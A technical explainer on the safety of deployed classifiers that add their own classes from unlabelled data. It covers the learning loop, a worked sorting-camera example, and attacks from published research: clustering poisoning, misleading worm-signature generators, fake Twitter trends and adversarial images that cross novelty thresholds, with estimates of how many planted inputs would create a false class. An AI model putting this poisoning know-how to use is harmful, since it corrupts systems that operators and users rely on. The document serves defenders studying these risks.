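# Safety of deployed models that add their own classes from unlabelled data

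## How a deployed model adds classes without human labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a customer's message, to one class from a list. Usually engineers train the model on examples that people have labelled, and neither the model nor the list changes after release. Some classifiers keep learning after release. They set aside inputs that fit none of their classes, group the similar ones, and turn a large enough group into a new class, with no person checking the result. Researchers call this field open-world learning. Its methods save labelling work and let a system adapt to new kinds of input, but bad inputs can then change the system as well as cause errors.

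### Why a fixed list of classes fails

A *known class* is one that the model learned from human labels before release. A classifier with only known classes assigns every input to the class with the highest score, however poor the match. It therefore always mislabels a *novel input*, one that belongs to none of the model's current classes. Zhu, Ma and colleagues point out in *Open-world Machine Learning* (2024) that it often does so with high confidence. One of their examples is a model trained on lung disease before COVID-19, which has no correct label for a COVID patient.

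Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, put the problem in mathematical form. They call the region that lies farther than some radius from every training example open space, $O$. If $f_y(x)$ is the model's score for class $y$ at point $x$, and $S_o$ is a ball that holds both the training examples and the open space, then the open space risk of class $y$ is

$$R_O(f_y)=\frac{\int_O f_y(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f_y(x)\,dx}$$

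An open space risk near one means that most of what the model would label "cat" is far from any cat in its training data. Bendale and Boult prove that if scores fall with distance from the training data, a rejection threshold can make this risk arbitrarily small. They add that the strictest threshold may leave a model that barely generalises.

A model that rejects an unfamiliar input avoids giving it a wrong label, but doesn't learn the new class. Many engineers collect the rejected inputs, label them and retrain the model. Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning After Model Deployment* that retraining from scratch takes time and computing power, and that examples of a new class often appear only sporadically.

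### With a human labeller, and without one

Bendale and Boult's definition of open-world recognition has three parts: a recogniser that can also output "unknown", a process that labels the unknowns, and a learner that adds the newly labelled classes without starting again. They write, "Ideally all of these steps should be automated", but assume that people supply the labels. A decade later, Kaymak and colleagues use much the same arrangement, in which a human co-worker or another knowledgeable agent names each novel input. They mention that a vision-language model might do the naming but could not guarantee correct labels.

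A human label names a new class and confirms that the class exists. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) replaces the person with a clustering algorithm. Clustering does neither job fully, because it shows that some inputs resemble each other, which is weaker evidence than a person's judgement that they belong together. *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification*, a University of Illinois Chicago overview by the computer scientist Bing Liu, nonetheless lists asking the user and automatic discovery as alternative ways to do the same task.

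### The loop, step by step

The design of Jafarzadeh and colleagues is a good one to follow because it spells out every stage.

1. Encode. An *encoder*, a neural network, turns each image into a vector of features, so that similar images lie close together. Jafarzadeh and colleagues joined the outputs of two encoders, one trained with labels on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and one trained without labels on pictures of places. Neither changed during the test.

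2. Detect. A *novelty detector* decides whether an input fits a present class or is novel. In six of their seven versions it compares the classifier's top probability with a threshold, set so that 95% of known images in a validation set pass. An image that fails goes to a second classifier, which holds the classes added since release, and counts as novel only if it fits none of those.

3. Buffer. The *buffer* stores flagged inputs until their number reaches the *retraining threshold*, the amount of buffered data that triggers clustering or a model update. Jafarzadeh and colleagues give their threshold as 250 images in one passage and 50 in another. A higher figure, they say, yields better clusters and slower learning.

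4. Cluster. An algorithm sorts the buffered inputs into *clusters*, sets of inputs that it has grouped as similar. Nobody can tell it how many to expect, which rules out standard methods such as k-means that need the number in advance. (Most research methods sidestep this: He, Liu and Han (2025), in *Category Discovery*, found that few methods for discovering novel categories estimate the number at all.) Jafarzadeh and colleagues used Finch, an algorithm that groups inputs by their nearest neighbours.

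5. Check. The *class-creation rule* sets the conditions that a cluster must meet to become a class. Here the cluster needs 20 images and has to pass a test of how widely they scatter.

6. Pseudo-label. Every image in an accepted cluster receives the same *pseudo-label*, a label that the system itself assigns and then uses for training. It is only a number. Nothing in the system connects it with a word or a meaning.

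7. Update. The classifier gains a *discovered class*, one made from a cluster without a human label. The simplest version stores a *prototype*, a feature vector that stands for the class, here the average of the cluster, and matches later images to the nearest one. The accepted images leave the buffer and the others wait for another round.

*Activation* is the moment a discovered class begins to affect the system's decisions. In this design, it immediately follows the update, so the enlarged classifier processes the next image. A builder could separate the two steps to allow time for an inspection.

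Jafarzadeh and colleagues scored their systems with a measure that combines accuracy on known images with the quality of grouping on novel ones. With five unseen classes and their best pair of encoders, a system that learned nothing new scored 0.48. The label-free loop scored between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the cluster check, and a system with human labels scored 0.72. The loop therefore achieved roughly a third to a half of the improvement that human labels brought. The researchers conclude that operational systems should still use human labelling to validate the results.

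### A running example

Those tests drew half of their images from unseen classes. Few deployed systems see a proportion close to that, and the proportion matters a great deal. In an invented example, a sorting camera sees 100,000 images a day, 100 of them from one unseen class. Its detector keeps 95% of known images out of the buffer and sends 70% of novel ones to it. Clustering starts at 1,000 buffered images, and a cluster needs 20 images to become a class. The 95% and the 20-image minimum follow Jafarzadeh and colleagues; the other figures are made up.

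| | Images a day | Sent to the buffer | Given an existing label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| Unseen class | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,065 | 94,935 |

Only 1.4% of the images in the buffer are novel. If half the incoming images were novel, as in the published tests, the same detector would fill the buffer with 93% novel images. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work on a camera whose buffer is almost entirely false alarms.

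The camera buffers 1,000 images roughly every five hours. Each batch holds about 14 images of the unseen class, but the system needs 20. If it empties the buffer after each round, only about one batch in fourteen will contain at least 20 by chance, and those images must still all land in the same cluster. If it keeps leftover images, as in the design of Jafarzadeh and colleagues, the twentieth arrives after about seven hours. This small storage decision can therefore determine whether the camera finds the class within a day or keeps missing it. The drawback of keeping leftovers is that thousands of misjudged images of known classes also stay in the buffer.

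### What the system may change

Systems that meet novel inputs differ in how much of themselves they can rewrite, and this largely sets how far a mistake can spread.

The most cautious design flags novel inputs, and perhaps stores them for a person to review, but leaves the released classifier unchanged. Jafarzadeh and colleagues call this an open-set recogniser. Poor inputs can cause errors or waste a reviewer's time, but they don't affect how the model classifies later inputs.

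A system may instead add classes while its encoder and existing prototypes stay fixed. SMILE and PHE, two methods for sorting images as they arrive, work this way. They compress each image's features into a short binary code and use such codes to represent classes. An error here adds an unwanted class, which an operator can in principle delete.

The next design lets prototypes move as well. Kaymak and colleagues keep a running average for each class added after release. When the system has seen $n_i$ examples of class $i$ and a new one arrives with features $z$, the prototype $\mu_i$ becomes

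$$\mu_i \leftarrow \frac{n_i\mu_i+z}{n_i+1}$$

The tenth example moves the prototype a tenth of the way towards that example, and the thousandth moves it a thousandth of the way, so early examples move it most. In their system, a person or another agent has labelled each example first, and the prototypes of the original classes never move. A label-free system that used the same formula would lack the first safeguard, and would have the second only if its builders added it.

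Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose the furthest-reaching design, *TALON*, which updates the encoder as well as the class list and prototypes from the unlabelled stream. They argue that keeping the encoder fixed wastes what it could learn from the new data. But because every class depends on the encoder, a bad update can shift the features of inputs unrelated to that update. *TALON* also has no buffer. A single image that doesn't resemble any existing prototype closely enough immediately creates a new class, and the system relies on small update steps to keep such one-image classes from becoming important.

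### Four ways to fail

One possible failure is that the model adds a false class, which its operators would not recognise as a class at all. Jafarzadeh and colleagues saw what they call garbage clusters, made of images that were far apart but were still each other's nearest neighbours. In the running example, 4,995 known images enter the buffer each day, and any 20 that share some oddity of lighting or damage could qualify as a new class. An attacker who wanted to plant a class would also need 20 suitable images, or 0.02% of a day's intake. This attack is an inference from the rule, and nobody has shown it on a running system.

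The system can also make the opposite error and miss a real new class or absorb it into an existing one. In the example, the system gives 30 images of the unseen class an existing label every day and never checks them again. The other 70 go to the buffer, where they may still fail to form a cluster.

Classes can also be wrongly split or merged. Wu and colleagues call the splitting of one class into many "category explosion". On a collection of 200 bird species, one version of SMILE produced 2,910 classes, while their own method, *TALON*, produced 153. That is much closer to 200, but because it is lower, some species must have been merged or lost. The comparison also somewhat favours *TALON*, because its figures come from a stronger encoder. Jafarzadeh and colleagues worry more about merging than splitting, because their system cannot separate two classes once it has joined them. They also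 describe a case where the system made one class of tree trunks and another of treetops, whereas the human labels divided the trees by species. Both clusters were sensible groups of pictures and had passed the automatic check, but they cut across the species that people wanted to distinguish.

Learning can also damage known classes. Updates may overwrite what the model had learned (catastrophic forgetting) or move an old prototype away from its class. Adding a class can cause errors even when every old parameter stays fixed. If the system matches images to the nearest prototype, a new prototype near an old one is assigned every image closer to it, including any that belong to the old class. Most versions built by Jafarzadeh and colleagues have some protection against this, because the original classifier handles each image first and the system considers discovered classes only for images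 it rejects. Their one version without that protection, which uses a single classifier for old and new classes, scored best with 5, 10 and 25 unseen classes and worst with 50. A developer who chose by benchmark score could easily pick the version without this protection.

Any of these failures can result from *poisoning*, which means supplying inputs meant to change what a system learns. They can also result from *unrepresentative data*, which misrepresent what the system will meet because they are skewed, duplicated or degraded (by a dirty lens, for example), without anyone intending to deceive. *Evasion* is a different attack, in which someone alters an input so that a fixed model misjudges it. The distinction is less clear in a system that learns from its inputs, since an image altered to fool the detector may also end up in the buffer. Jafarzadeh and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested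 with ordinary benchmark images and no attacker, so their results show how often the loop fails without interference, but not how much worse an attacker could make it.

### Where such systems run today

Systems similar to the loop are already in commercial use, mostly where a mistake wastes attention or money. Sentry, a company that monitors software for faults, groups incoming error reports into "issues". It first tries simple text matching. If that finds nothing, it encodes the error and compares it with stored errors from the same project. The error joins an existing issue if the match is close enough, and otherwise opens a new one. A single error can open an issue because there is no buffer or minimum group size. Sentry's *Better, faster, less wrong* reports that this grouping is on by default for all customers and that, by the company's own figures, a new model in service since April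 2026 cut wrong merges from 8% to 4%. The 8% was an average, and under the old model the rate in some projects had run from 30% to 60%. Sentry considers wrong merges the worse kind of error because they conceal a new fault inside an old issue, so it calibrated the new model to favour keeping errors separate. The system adds classes on its own, but its encoder changes only when engineers release a new version. Unlike the loop, it does not start from a human-labelled set of known classes.

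Microsoft sells a similar system for customer service. According to Microsoft, its Customer Intent Agent uses generative AI to discover "intents", the reasons customers get in touch, from past conversations. Microsoft's *Intent-based routing transforms customer support with AI* describes how these intents help determine where a query goes. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2025), a notice to customers, announced that from 31 October 2025 operators could have intents promoted into self-service in a semi-autonomous or fully autonomous mode. Promotion corresponds to activation in the loop. The notice restricts automatic promotion to "high-confidence, low-risk intents", so Microsoft evidently sees a need for a gate at that point.

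The complete loop, in which a human-trained classifier detects and clusters unfamiliar inputs and then retrains on its own pseudo-labels, appears to exist only in research, and even there it is fairly new as a single system. *OpenHAIV* (2025), a framework that joins detection, discovery and incremental learning, says that existing approaches typically handle these separately. Parmar and Thakur (2025), in *OpenCML*, also combine discovery with incremental learning, and report a best average accuracy of 82.54% over four rounds and a minimum of 65.87%. *TALON*, which goes furthest in what it lets unlabelled data change, has results on seven standard image collections. Papers in this field often cite self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as reasons for the work. Zhu and colleagues describe a car that slows for an unfamiliar object, forms a class for it and learns from a few examples, but they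 present this as something the methods could make possible and name no car that does it.

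## Who can influence the data, and what has happened in practice

Anyone who can supply inputs to the loop has some influence over its classes. A threat model sets out who those people are, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Without one, nobody can tell whether a minimum of 20 images per class is strict or lax, because that depends on how hard 20 images are to supply.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

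The threat model in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) fits the loop well. It covers only the clustering step, so applying it to the other steps is an inference.

Attackers can differ in which inputs to a clustering system they want to affect and what they want to damage. A targeted attack changes how the system groups a chosen set of inputs, while an indiscriminate one may change the grouping of any input. An attack on integrity puts particular inputs in the wrong group and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. An attack on availability makes the clustering too poor to use, and an attack on privacy uses the clusters to infer information about users.

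Biggio and colleagues describe two attacks in detail, one that worsens the whole clustering and one that hides chosen inputs inside an existing cluster. The loop also lets an attacker build a new cluster that passes the class-creation rule and becomes a class. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on training data, also lists the backdoor, where a model behaves normally unless an input contains a particular trigger.

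An attacker's knowledge can include the data, the features, the clustering algorithm and its settings. Attackers rarely know the stored data exactly, but they can often collect similar data from the same source. A builder who uses a publicly available encoder reveals the features to attackers.

The last part is capability. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker can add inputs, up to some maximum number, but has no access to the rest of the data. Of their assumptions, this one matters most for the loop. Their example is a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable computer that researchers leave open to collect malicious software. Anyone can send it a few samples, but they can't access the others. Attackers may also be limited in how far they can disguise an input, since malicious software must still run and a spam email must still convey its message.

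An outsider in this position can't write labels either, but can influence them indirectly, because images that cluster together share a pseudo-label.

Biggio and colleagues combine these parts into an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a set of inputs $\mathcal{A}$, which may be empty, and can turn it into any set $\mathcal{A}'$ that their capability $\Omega(\mathcal{A})$ allows. The details of the system are $\theta$, and the probability distribution $\mu$ describes the attacker's uncertainty about them. The best attack solves

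$$\max_{\mathcal{A}'\in\Omega(\mathcal{A})}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\big[g(\mathcal{A}';\theta)\big]$$

where $g$ measures how close the result comes to the attacker's goal. For an attack on the whole clustering, $g$ can depend on how many pairs of inputs were together before the attack and apart after it, or the reverse.

A defender can shrink $\Omega$ by capping how many inputs one source may contribute, make $\mu$ more uncertain by keeping thresholds secret, and reduce the payoff $g$ by restricting what a new class may do. Secrecy is the least dependable of these, because settings leak and attackers can experiment. It is safer to assume the attacker knows the whole system, as Biggio and colleagues did when they derived attacks that badly distorted the clusters by adding a fairly small percentage of samples.

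An attacker can also experiment more easily against the loop than against clustering alone. A clustering program has no live classifier to test, so Biggio and colleagues consider only attackers who act through the data. The loop classifies every input as it arrives, so someone who can see the labels could submit variations of an object, find out which ones the system fails to recognise, and fill the buffer with those. This too is an inference, since Biggio and colleagues' framework covers only clustering.

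### The threat model for the sorting camera

Anyone who can place an object in front of the sorting camera can add images, but can't see the buffer or change what it holds. (Someone with access to the storage could do far more, and stopping them is a matter for ordinary access control.)

| | Outside attacker | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A supplier, customer or worker who places objects on the line | A scratched lens, a failing lamp, or one site that sends far more images than the others |
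| Goal | Plant a false class, stop a real one from forming, or flood the buffer | None |
| Knowledge | May know the encoder and guess the 20-image minimum; may see labels, but not the buffer | None, so it doesn't adapt when the builder changes a rule |
| Capability | Adds a limited number of images; cannot edit stored ones | Can affect every image from one camera until someone repairs it |
| Main limit | Must avoid attention | Makes no attempt to hide, but nobody may be looking |

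If the detector treats planted images like other novel ones, it sends 70% of them to the buffer, so an attacker who wants 20 buffered images must submit about 29. If the system keeps leftover images between rounds, the attacker can submit five a day and finish in about six days. If it empties the buffer after each round, all 29 have to arrive within about five hours. Keeping leftover images therefore helps the system add rare real classes, but it also helps a patient attacker.

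A small planted class is a more realistic threat than a flooded buffer, because flooding takes much more effort. The camera already buffers 5,065 images a day, so an attacker would have to add the same number of planted images to make up half of each batch. To get that many into the buffer, the attacker would need to submit more than 7,000 a day, which people working near the camera would probably notice.

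An accident can reach the 20-image minimum faster than either. Suppose a lamp starts to fail at a site that sends 1,000 images a day, and the detector flags half of them. The buffer then receives about 20 images an hour with the same odd colour cast, so it reaches the minimum in about an hour. The images must still form a cluster that passes the scatter test, but the shared cast makes that more likely.

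Builders need to test against both accidental and deliberate changes to the data, because a system that copes with accidents may still fail under attack. Biggio and colleagues warn that research on how clustering holds up under random disturbance can't show whether it will withstand an attacker, whose changes are aimed at the algorithm.

### Programs that wrote their own worm signatures

Published cases can establish that a kind of failure happens, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because people seldom write up systems that ran for years without trouble. None of the systems described below ran the whole loop, but each shared some of its steps.

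The closest practical example dates from the mid-2000s, when researchers were building automatic defences against worms, malicious programs that spread from computer to computer. Firewalls block a known worm by its signature, a pattern of bytes that identifies it. Writing signatures by hand was too slow to stop a fast worm, so researchers built programs that collected suspicious traffic and generated signatures from the patterns it shared. The University of Cambridge reports that one of these programs, Honeycomb, produced detailed signatures for the Slammer and Code Red worms on an ordinary consumer internet connection.

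A later program called Polygraph had most of the loop's steps. One component flagged suspicious traffic and stored it in a pool, which corresponds to the novelty detector and the buffer. A clustering algorithm then grouped the traffic, merging groups only while the resulting signature matched an acceptably small amount of normal traffic. This condition worked like a class-creation rule. Activation would happen when a firewall started using the signature. Unlike the loop, Polygraph looked for only one kind of thing, worms.

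Researchers carried out the attacks on these programs as experiments. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, say that nobody had yet deployed automatic signature generators widely, so real attackers had little to gain.

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with a pool that was 80% irrelevant traffic. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that 50% could be enough to stop it reliably producing useful signatures if an attacker chose the irrelevant traffic. The paper's simulated worm sent harmless decoys alongside its real copies. The decoys were similar enough to the copies to end up in the pool, and they caused the clustering algorithm to group the wrong traffic together.

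According to Perdisci and colleagues, the weakness arose because the designers of such programs tried to handle bad data during signature generation and paid little attention to what entered the pool beforehand. This matters for the sorting camera, where 98.6% of the buffered images are already false alarms. The Polygraph results give a builder good reason to doubt that clustering can tolerate almost anything, even if it works with that many false alarms.

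Cleaning the pool would not have solved the problem, because Newsome and colleagues misled the generator even when its pool held only real, correctly labelled worms. The worm carried irrelevant features, which the generator included in its signature. Later copies left some of these features out, so the signature did not match them. The researchers then modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers and assumed that each improved signature reached every computer at once, an assumption that favours the defence. A worm that only varied its appearance infected about 5,000 computers before a correct signature stopped it, while the misleading worm infected 330,000.

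The same could happen in the loop, though this is again an inference. A person might correctly confirm that every image in a cluster shows the same new object. But if the images also share a background or marking that an attacker chose, the prototype will include it, and the class may then miss the object in other settings.

One version of Polygraph resisted this trick because it set its threshold using normal traffic, which the worm's extra features did not affect. Newsome and colleagues got round that defence by giving the worm features found in a small part of the normal traffic, so the generator had to either block that traffic or miss the worm entirely. Setting thresholds on data that outsiders cannot easily influence helps, but an attacker who knows what normal data look like can still exploit the overlap between normal and malicious data.

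They also assumed that the generator kept its old samples each time it learned. If it discarded them, they say, an attacker could prevent it from ever reaching a correct signature. So discarding old images to hinder a slow attacker may make a different attack easier.

A signature generator can also do damage by blocking too much. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, describe attacks that make it produce signatures matching legitimate traffic, so that the defence cuts off the service it protects. The equivalent in the loop would be a discovered class that absorbs images that belong to a known class.

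A system can test each new signature on stored normal traffic and reject it if it matches too much, but Chung and Mok (2007) argue in *Advanced Allergy Attacks* that this remedy doesn't work when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They analysed two attacks designed to get past the test and tried them on Polygraph and a similar program, Hamsa. The attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google. Testing a discovered class on stored images of known classes before activating it is still sensible, but relying on that test alone would be a mistake.

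Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a small share of planted inputs can mistrain safety classifiers that retrain automatically on newly seen attacks.

### Fake trends on Twitter

Attackers have targeted Twitter's trends list, a system that millions of people used. The list showed topics that had suddenly become popular, and an algorithm refreshed it every five minutes from recent tweets. Like the class-adding loop, it promoted a topic when enough similar inputs arrived and activated it immediately, although it had no encoder and did not retrain a classifier.

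Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* that operators were using large groups of accounts to post a chosen keyword at almost the same time, then delete the tweets within minutes. The keyword could still trend because Twitter's trending algorithm didn't check whether the tweets it had counted still existed.

The researchers used an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They labelled 2,010 trends by hand, one from each day they sampled, and trained a classifier to look for other attacks. They found more than 19,000 fake trends and at least 108,000 participating accounts. Fake trends made up at least 47% of the daily top five in Turkey and at least 20% of the top ten worldwide. These figures measure how often attacks succeeded, but only on one platform, where agencies openly sold places on the list. They can't be used to estimate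 that rate for a sorting camera, where a false class might benefit no one.

A rule requiring many different sources would not have stopped these attacks on its own. Some of the accounts were compromised accounts of real people, who kept using them normally while the operators posted and deleted tweets in the background. The researchers confirmed this by signing up their own account to a scheme that offered free followers and collected passwords. Over six months, the operators used the account to send 563 tweets. Records of past contributors might help more, since *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) reports that the same sets of accounts took part in multiple attacks.

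Some fake Twitter trends later attracted real support. A slogan against Syrian refugees started a wide public argument, after which most of the tweets about it came from real users. An advertisement for a café, however, drew no interest beyond the accounts that had promoted it. A planted class could similarly gain support if it began to absorb ordinary images after activation. Its later members would look genuine, and only a record of the first ones would show how the class started. This is an inference from Twitter, which had no prototypes to update.

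Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the attacks in July 2019, and the company acknowledged them. The researchers wrote again in June 2020, and the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a better-known but less informative case of coordinated users misusing a public system. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it posted racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Like the loop, Tay was exposed to unreviewed public input, but it is hard to say how much it learned from that input, because users could also get it to repeat their words on request.

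### How NELL's mistakes accumulated

The errors of the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, multiplied without anyone attacking it. NELL was a research system that began reading web pages in January 2010 to collect facts, which its designers called beliefs. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that it started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL used these examples to find new beliefs, then retrained its components on the beliefs it had accepted, so it shared the loop's pseudo-labelling and update steps. It did not create categories at that stage, although *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports that it later began to propose its own relations.

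The first run lasted 67 days and 66 rounds of learning. People then checked a random sample of 100 beliefs from each third of the run. The last column below is the error rate they found multiplied by the number of beliefs.

| Rounds | Beliefs added | Estimated correct | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

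With samples of 100, each percentage could be wrong by up to about ten points, which is far too little to explain the fall. Carlson and colleagues think the fall came partly from NELL finding the easiest facts first, leaving harder ones for later rounds, and partly from mistakes leading to more mistakes.

In one example, NELL began with the correct belief that cookies are baked goods. From web pages about browser settings, one component learned that the phrase "are enabled in" often follows the word "cookies", and treated the phrase as a sign of baked goods. It then proposed "persistent cookies" as a new baked good. A second component, which used the form of words, also gave this a high score because the phrase ended in "cookies". NELL accepted a belief if one component was more than 90% confident or if several less confident ones agreed, so it classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good.

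The designers chose components they expected to make different mistakes, and they consider this choice successful in general. In this case, though, both components had learned from the same earlier pseudo-labels, so their agreement added little evidence. A builder who uses two automatic checks in the loop should find out whether both depend on the same pseudo-labels.

The overall figures also hid large differences between categories. In samples of 25, record labels stayed at 100% correct throughout, while card games fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero. Carlson and colleagues blame the amount of casino spam on the web, which led NELL to accept strings of advertising words as names of games. The spammers were presumably not targeting NELL, so this is a case of unrepresentative data rather than poisoning. NELL added 2,472 card games in the final third of the run, more than twice as many as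 in the first two thirds combined, so an operator who tracked only the growth of each category could have mistaken these errors for progress.

That version of NELL could not recover by itself, because it never withdrew a belief it had accepted. During the run, people only approved the inference rules that one component proposed, which took a few minutes after every ten rounds, and nobody routinely checked the beliefs. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, the team later noticed that some categories were lagging in accuracy and began to spend a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct. NELL then held nearly 440,000 beliefs. By 2015 it held more than 80 million, and by then its daily task also included removing incorrect old beliefs.

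## Setting the novelty detector

Like NELL, the loop doesn't recheck what it has accepted, so a novel image that the novelty detector classifies as familiar never reaches the later steps. The experiments below tested only detection, and none of the detectors fed a buffer, so any conclusions about the whole loop are inferences.

### How a detector scores an image

A detector gives each image a score for familiarity and flags the image as novel if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is softmax confidence. A classifier computes a number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

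$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The detector uses the largest class probability. This takes almost no compute, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues use it in most versions of their loop. However, the probabilities always add up to one, so they only measure how well an object fits each known class relative to the others. If the sorting camera's known classes are bottle, can and carton, a vase that looks a little like a bottle and nothing like the other two may score 0.98 for "bottle".

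Using the logits directly removes that constraint, but known and novel images may still get similar scores. *COSTARR* (2025) compares 40 known images with the novel images that a network was most confident about. The average logit was 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the novel ones. The two groups' features looked quite different, but multiplying each feature by a class weight shrank the difference.

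A second kind of score measures distance in feature space, where each class has a prototype $\mu_k$. If $z$ is the image's feature vector, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest prototype:

$$d(x)=\min_k\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies within a class, so a deviation counts less in a feature that varies a lot. A large distance means a low familiarity score. Some detectors measure the distance to nearby training images instead of to the prototype.

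The same distance can be ordinary for a class with varied images and extraordinary for a uniform one. Extreme-value models deal with this by fitting a separate curve to the largest distances within each class, because the edge of the class matters here and its centre doesn't. With a Weibull curve, the probability that distance $d$ is too large for class $k$ is

$$P_k(d)=1-e^{-(d/\lambda_k)^{\kappa_k}}$$

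where $\lambda_k$ and $\kappa_k$ come from the fit. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes a method that applies such a model to a network's second-to-last layer to compute a probability of rejection. A weakness follows from the design. Damaged or mislabelled training images tend to lie far from the prototype, so a few of them can have a large effect on the curve and stretch the class.

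None of these scores works well when a novel class closely resembles a known one. According to *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the two classes overlap in feature space and the model becomes overconfident about the novel images. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) replaces the single threshold with a test of whether there is enough evidence specific to the predicted class to accept the image. On birds, aircraft and a difficult set of ImageNet photographs, this method substantially reduced confident false acceptances while rejecting the same share of known images.

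### Choosing the threshold

The usual rule, as in the loop described earlier, is to set the threshold so that 95% of held-back known images pass. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, hold back 10% of the known data for this. The procedure needs no novel images, which is useful because nobody has a representative sample of classes they haven't seen yet. But it controls only how many known images the detector wrongly flags, and not how many novel images it misses, which depends on what those images are.

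Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested six detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Every detector was set to accept 95% of known images. One that uses the Mahalanobis distance missed 7.3% of novel images from ImageNet but 76.5% of those from a set of internet photographs. Changing the network architecture had as large an effect. The Outlier Exposure detector caught all images of random noise with one architecture but missed 99.5% of one kind of noise with another.

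The running example assumes that the detector misses 30% of novel images. That is plausible for an unseen class that looks distinctive, but optimistic for one that resembles a known class. Stoica and colleagues' detector, using a network trained on ImageNet, missed about 30% of images from a collection of plants and animals, but 77% from a collection whose classes are close to ImageNet's. A builder should measure the miss rate on known classes left out of training, including a few that resemble the classes that remain.

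The number of held-back images also limits how strict the threshold can be. With 1,000 of them, a 99% threshold depends on the ten lowest scores. By chance alone, the true share of known images that it rejects could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. For the sorting camera, that means roughly 500 to 1,700 false alarms a day.

### What the threshold does to the buffer

If a share $\pi$ of all images is novel, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of known images and flags a share $r$ of novel ones, then the novel share of the buffer is

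$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

For the camera, $\pi$ is 0.001, $a$ is 0.95 and $r$ is 0.7, which gives the 1.4% found earlier. Raising $a$ to 0.99 cuts the false alarms from 4,995 a day to 999. If the detector still flagged 70 novel images, they would make up 6.5% of all flagged images, but a threshold that passes more known images also passes more novel ones.

How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that known and novel scores follow bell curves of the same width, placed so that the 95% row matches the example.

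| Known images accepted | Known images buffered per day | Novel images buffered | Novel images missed | Novel share of buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,990 | 81 | 19 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 4,995 | 70 | 30 | 1.4% |
| 99% | 999 | 44 | 56 | 4.2% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 18 | 82 | 15% |

At 99%, the buffer is three times as pure, but the camera gives an existing label to 56 novel images a day instead of 30. Some unseen classes also lose more images than others. If an unseen class resembles a known one so closely that the detector flags only 25 of its 100 images at 95%, it would flag nine at 99% under the same assumptions. The system would then be slowest to discover the classes it most easily confuses with others.

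For this camera, the stricter setting still has the advantage that a batch of 1,000 buffered images would hold about 42 novel ones instead of 14, although the batch would take 23 hours to fill instead of about five. But the stricter setting also makes flooding easier, because fewer ordinary images enter the buffer each day. An attacker could make up half of each batch with about 2,400 images a day instead of more than 7,000, even though the detector would keep a larger share of the attacker's images out of the buffer.

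A builder can avoid part of this trade-off by using two thresholds. The system withholds a label from any image below the looser threshold, so that it doesn't act on a bad guess, and adds an image to the buffer only if it also falls below the stricter one. With thresholds of 95% and 99%, the camera would withhold a label from 5,065 images a day and store 1,043 of them. This keeps the lower error rate and the purer buffer, but the stricter threshold still delays the discovery of classes that look familiar.

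### Images altered to cross the threshold

An attacker can push an image across the threshold in either direction. In the notation of Stoica and colleagues, where $S$ is the familiarity score and $\delta$ is the change to the image, the attacker solves one of two problems:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}S(x+\delta)\ \text{ for a known image},\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}S(x+\delta)\ \text{ for a novel image}$$

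The limit $\epsilon$ on the change is commonly 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. In most tests, the attacker knows the whole model and can calculate which small changes move the score fastest.

An attacker can fill the buffer by altering known images so that the detector flags them as novel. The detector flags about one ordinary known image in twenty, so an alteration that worked every time would make each submitted image twenty times as likely to enter the buffer. Flagging a tampered image might count as a success in a system that only rejects inputs, but here it lets the attacker supply training data. If enough altered images of bottles clustered together, the system could create a second bottle class that competes with the first. This last step is an inference, because these studies tested only the detector.

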